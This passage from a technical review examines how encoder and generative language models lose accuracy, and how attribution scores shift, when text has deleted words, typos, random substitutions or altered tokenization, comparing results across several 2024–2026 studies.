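| None ("The beautiful images and solemn words") | 99.1% | – |
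| beautiful | 97.6% | −1.5 |
| images | 96.4% | −1.2 |
| solemn | 71.7% | −24.7 |
| The | 86.0% | +14.3 |
| and | 94.8% | +8.8 |

These scores depend on what takes each word's place. If they measured importance directly, "solemn" would be 16 times as important as "beautiful", and "The" and "and" would be strong evidence against a favourable review, which is absurd. Replacing "The" and "and" raised the probability by 23 points, so unfamiliar input alone can apparently change it almost as much as replacing "solemn" did. When Crothers and colleagues deleted the words instead, removing "solemn" lowered the probability by only 8.4 points.

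Unfamiliar input can also distort comparisons between models. One measure of explanation quality counts how many important words a program has to replace before the label changes. On Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate, but the label never changed for 9% of the comments with BERT and 86% with RoBERTa. The likely explanation is that once all the words are hidden, BERT labels a comment "toxic", as about 9% of the comments were, while RoBERTa labels it "not toxic", as about 91% were. If so, the measure mostly reflects each model's default answer, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train. Crothers and colleagues advise against using such measures to compare the interpretability of different models, though they accept them for comparing explanations of the same model.

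Gradient-based methods measure how the output responds to small changes in the token vectors, so they don't have to remove any words. Some still give the model unfamiliar input. Integrated gradients, which ranked the words in the example above, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the real text. In that example the baseline was a zero vector for each token, and Hase and colleagues had found that BERT handles zero vectors badly.

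A model's confidence doesn't indicate which explanations to trust either. Marjanović and colleagues compared gradient-based scores with the words people marked as important. For RoBERTa on SST-2, including altered texts, agreement was slightly worse when uncertainty was higher (correlations between −0.07 and −0.36), but on the hate speech posts it was better (0.20 to 0.40). Brom and Weigang likewise found only a weak relationship between confidence in a decision and how faithfully an explanation reflected the model's behaviour.

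Marjanović and colleagues suggest using unstable explanations as a warning sign when confidence stays high. RoBERTa's importance scores changed most under unknown tokens and leetspeak, which also greatly reduced its accuracy. But this compares kinds of noise, and doesn't show that unstable scores can identify the individual texts a classifier gets wrong.

Madsen and colleagues' masked fine-tuning makes removal-based scores easier to interpret, but only for the newly trained classifier, not for one already in use.

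## Whether other encoders and generative models are less sensitive

A generative design alone doesn't make a model less sensitive to altered text. When Marjanović and colleagues altered words in SST-2 sentences, fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT lost about as much accuracy as RoBERTa did. A newer encoder or another generative model might still be less sensitive than RoBERTa, which dates from 2019.

Newer encoders don't seem to be less sensitive either. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) compared how well RoBERTa and ModernBERT sort products from the online shop Flipkart into categories, with about 18 training examples per category. On unaltered text, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 score of 70.8 and ModernBERT had 69.8. Averaged over nine altered test sets, their scores fell to 63.2 and 51.5, respectively.

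*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) repeated the earlier word-deletion experiments with more models. Deleting nouns from the STS-B test texts lowered RoBERTa's score from 89.9 to 55.8 and ModernBERT's from 89.2 to 53.1. On CoLA, RoBERTa's score fell from 58.8 to 15.3 and ModernBERT's from 58.9 to 13.7.

### The rate of decline when words are missing

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, studied whether differently built models decline at the same rate as noise increases. They started with nine sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into one vector so that programs can compare sentences by meaning. They deleted words or replaced characters with random ones, at rates ε from 0 to 50%. At each rate, they measured the correlation ρ between the models' similarity scores for STS-B sentence pairs and human ratings, and fitted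 the curve

ρ(ε) / ρ(0) = *A* e<sup>−*k*ε</sup> + (1 − *A*)

Dividing by ρ(0) gives every model a score of 1 on ordinary text. The rate of decline is *k*. *A* was about 1 for all nine models, so the curve is a simple exponential.

When words were deleted, *k* was between 1.41 and 1.57 for every model. At *k* = 1.5, deleting a fifth of the words leaves a model with e<sup>−0.3</sup> = 74% of its original correlation. When characters were replaced, *k* ranged from 5.68 to 8.70.

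The next table shows how far apart the models' curves were. Spread is the standard deviation across models divided by the mean across models, averaged over the noise rates.

| Models | Spread, words deleted | Spread, characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sentence-embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Eight encoders after pre-training only | 14.3% | 29.7% |
| The same eight after contrastive training | 2.8% | 13.0% |
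| 18 generative models | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Contrastive training teaches a model to give sentences with related meanings similar vectors. Tao and colleagues took 50,000 pairs from SNLI in which the first sentence implies the second, and trained eight encoders, including RoBERTa, for 5,000 steps. If *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between the vectors of sentence *i* and candidate partner *j*, the training error for sentence *i* is

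−log [ exp(*s*<sub>ii</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>/τ) ]

The error is small when a sentence is much more similar to its partner than to the other candidates. With τ = 0.05, the value used here, a partner whose similarity is 0.2 higher than another candidate's gets e<sup>4</sup> (about 55) times that candidate's weight.

After this training, when a fifth of the words were missing, the eight encoders kept between 72% and 77% of their original correlation, and RoBERTa kept 75%. Tao and colleagues conclude that models decline similarly because of the training objective, not the architecture.

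That conclusion may not extend to sentiment classifiers, which learn from labels instead of sentence pairs. The comparison with encoders that have only been pre-trained may also exaggerate the effect. These encoders usually give poor sentence vectors, and dividing by a low starting score magnifies small differences between models.

Deleting words also doesn't add false evidence, whereas replacing them with unrelated words can. Tao and colleagues tested only synonyms as whole-word replacements, for which the spread was 3.3%. Unrelated words could separate the models more.

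### Why typos separate the models

Tao and colleagues attribute the wider spread under character noise to tokenization. Deleting a word leaves the other tokens unchanged, while a misspelled word breaks into smaller pieces that vary by tokenizer. In their measurements, changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, and deleting one word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

Two of their results support this explanation. The spread under character noise fell from 14.2% to between 5.6% and 8.6% when they compared only embedding models with the same tokenizer. They also gave the same contrastive training to CANINE, an encoder that reads single characters. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its original correlation, compared with 49% to 55% for three encoders that read pieces of words.

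However, changing 10% of characters affects many more words than deleting 10% of words. About 41% of five-letter words would contain at least one error (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Deleting 41% of the words would leave e<sup>−0.615</sup> = 54% of the original correlation, and the nine embedding models kept 51% to 63% with 10% of characters replaced. By this rough calculation, a misspelled word does about as much harm as a missing one, and character noise looks worse mainly because it affects more words.

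*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) compared BERT on SST-2 with PIXEL, an encoder that reads an image of the text and so needs no tokenizer. At a typo rate of 40%, BERT's token sequences were 29.8% longer than on clean text. BERT lost 20.4% of its original accuracy, while PIXEL lost 3.5%. Since both models are encoders, BERT's sensitivity to typos can't come from the encoder design alone.

Tokenization explains much less of Harel and colleagues' results. Their replacements are ordinary tokens from RoBERTa's vocabulary, so merging doesn't break words into unfamiliar pieces.

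### Unchanged text, split differently

Changing how a word is split into tokens can lower a model's accuracy even when the spelling stays the same. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* gives the example of "revolution", which might normally be a single token but can also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". In that study, Llama-1b was fine-tuned on questions about the letters in words, and its accuracy was 94.0% with the usual splits and 29.8 points lower with random ones.

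Fine-tuning on varied splits removed most of this loss. With light variation, the drop was between 4.8 and 11.7 points, depending on how the program chose the splits. With more variation, the drop was below one point, and some models did slightly better on random splits. Accuracy on the usual splits stayed between 92.8% and 96.2%.

Questions about letters are an extreme case, because the answer depends on the letters inside each token. The larger Llama-8b, with ten solved examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, lost 13.6 points on the letter questions but only 1.9 to 7.4 on six ordinary question sets. Sentiment classification is probably closer to the ordinary questions, although the study didn't test it.

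### Encoders and generative models on noisy Bangla

In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) compared encoders and generative models on event detection in Bangla news, where a model has to find the word that signals an event, such as "injured", and assign it to one of 40 types. They fine-tuned both kinds of model on clean news text and tested them on clean text, automatic transcripts of news broadcasts, and clean text with 10% to 40% of the words misspelled. They then repeated the fine-tuning with transcripts added to the training data.

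The table gives macro-F1 for the larger model of each family, first after clean training and then after mixed training. The drop is the clean score minus the average of the two noisy scores.

| Model | Clean text | Transcripts | Misspelled text | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT large (encoder) | 68.9 → 68.8 | 58.3 → 69.4 | 50.3 → 52.4 | 14.6 → 7.9 |
| XLM-R large (encoder) | 70.6 → 71.2 | 56.9 → 69.3 | 61.4 → 62.3 | 11.4 → 5.3 |
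| Gemma 3 4B (generative) | 60.6 → 65.6 | 59.5 → 65.4 | 53.7 → 59.1 | 4.0 → 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (generative) | 57.6 → 65.0 | 55.2 → 66.4 | 54.6 → 61.6 | 2.7 → 1.0 |

The generative models' scores dropped less than XLM-R's on noisy text, and Sijan and colleagues conclude that generative models are much more robust. However, the generative models also started from lower scores. After clean training, XLM-R still averaged 59.2 on the two noisy sets, compared with 56.6 for Gemma and 54.9 for Llama. It also remained ahead after mixed training. Someone who expects noisy text and cares about the final score would have reason to choose XLM-R.

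Mixed training roughly halved the encoders' drops, but almost all of the gain was on transcripts. BanglaBERT gained 11 points on transcripts and two on misspelled text, while XLM-R gained 12 and one, respectively. Part of the gain may come from the style and amount of training data rather than from exposure to noise. The transcripts contain different sentences from the clean test set, in the style of spoken news, so training on them also teaches the model that style. The mixed training set was also nearly twice as large.

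The generative models had their clearest advantage when the word that signals the event was misspelled. When only the surrounding words were misspelled, most differences between the two kinds of model were not statistically significant, and XLM-R often beat the smaller generative models. An encoder might similarly struggle with a short film review in which "awful" is misspelled.

### Do the two noise studies disagree?

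Tao and colleagues found that architecture matters little under word-level noise, but they never compared encoders and generative models on the same scale. Their finding is therefore easier to reconcile with that of Sijan and colleagues, who found a large difference between the two kinds of model.

For generative models, Tao and colleagues measured how far noise shifts the next-token probabilities, using 1 − JS, where JS (Jensen–Shannon divergence) is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and at most log 2, about 0.69. The curves therefore can't fall below 0.31, which keeps the spread small. When they rescaled JS by each model's maximum, the spreads were 5.7% for missing words and 7.0% for character noise, much closer together than in the table above. Similar curves among generative models don't show that those models lose as much accuracy as encoders.

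The type of noise also differed. Misspellings are character noise, and Tao and colleagues found differences between models under that kind of noise too. A Bangla model also has to identify one exact word, so a single error can make its answer wrong, while a similarity score depends on the whole sentence.

Model size seems to have opposite effects in the two studies. On noisy Bangla, the score dropped 6.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B but only 2.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, however, character noise changed the output of the larger ones more, with a JS of 0.31 at 3 billion parameters and 0.36 at 72 billion. A changed output isn't necessarily a worse answer, so the Bangla scores are better evidence about accuracy. In the Bangla study, though, the large versions of the encoders BanglaBERT and XLM-R both had slightly bigger drops than the base versions.

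Size also can't explain the whole difference between the two kinds of model. Llama 3.2 1B has only about twice as many parameters as XLM-R large, but its drop was five points smaller. Sijan and colleagues also trained the two kinds differently, updating all of the encoders' weights but training only small added matrices in the generative models. This may have preserved more of what the generative models learned from messy text in pre-training, though nobody has tested that here.

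### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Many users now prompt generative models without fine-tuning them. These models haven't adapted to a set of clean training texts, so they might lose less accuracy on altered ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this by deleting nouns from MNLI and the harder ANLI. In the table, *R* is the percentage of each model's lead over guessing that remained after the deletion.

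| Model | MNLI accuracy, ordinary text | *R* without nouns, MNLI | *R* without nouns, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 23 |

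RoBERTa kept the largest share on MNLI and ranked in the middle on ANLI. The dataset mattered far more than whether a model was fine-tuned or prompted. It also mattered far more than model size, since the two OLMo models were almost equal on MNLI. Grok, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept the largest share on ANLI, but its figures come from just 400 examples per task.

Most of the generative models' figures include a correction for answer bias. When the MNLI examples had no nouns, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest. DeepSeek's *R* on MNLI is 49 with this correction and 22 without it. The lower figure applies to a user who reads the model's answers directly.

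Removing nouns from the five examples in the prompt didn't help either, whereas fine-tuning on text without nouns does help RoBERTa on MNLI.

Results for small, natural edits are more mixed. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) made about 100 test examples for each kind of edit, such as a typo, a synonym or a negation, and counted how often a model went from right to wrong or the reverse. On working out whom a pronoun refers to, fine-tuned BERT averaged 12.7%, between the fine-tuned generative models GPT-2 (13.2%) and T5 (11.9%). Prompted GPT-5 averaged 7.7%, but GPT-4o did no better than BERT. On sentiment, the prompted models were more stable overall. On finding names in text, however, GPT-5 (9.3%) and DeepSeek R1 (13.0%) were less stable than BERT (7.4%).

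A model can also treat altered text as normal without classifying it well. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) deleted or masked important words in SST-2 sentences and checked whether two versions of Gemma-2b assigned the result a lower probability than 99% of ordinary sentences. The fine-tuned version did so for at most 2.3% of the altered texts, and the prompted version for 20% to 99.8%. They take this as a sign that fine-tuned models are more resilient. But the test didn't measure accuracy, and the result could equally mean that fine-tuning on labels makes a model worse at recognising unusual text.

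### Sentiment text with random words

No published study appears to have tested encoders like ModernBERT, or generative models from 2026, on sentiment texts with randomly replaced words. The closest results come from older generative models.

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on SST-2 and replaced random characters in the test sentences. Accuracy fell from 91% to 83% with 10% of characters replaced, and to 55% with 30% replaced, which leaves only about one in six five-letter words intact. Fine-tuning on noisy text raised accuracy at 30% replacement to 74% without lowering it on clean sentences. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised accuracy at 30% replacement by only five points and lowered accuracy on clean text by three.

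Fang and colleagues' random substitutes are closer to token merging. Their four prompted models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored between 58% and 71% on SST-2, while RoBERTa, with well under a tenth as many parameters, scored 75% when random pairs altered only its test texts. The two experiments may not have altered the same share of tokens, but their results provide no evidence that a generative model of that size is less sensitive to unrelated words.
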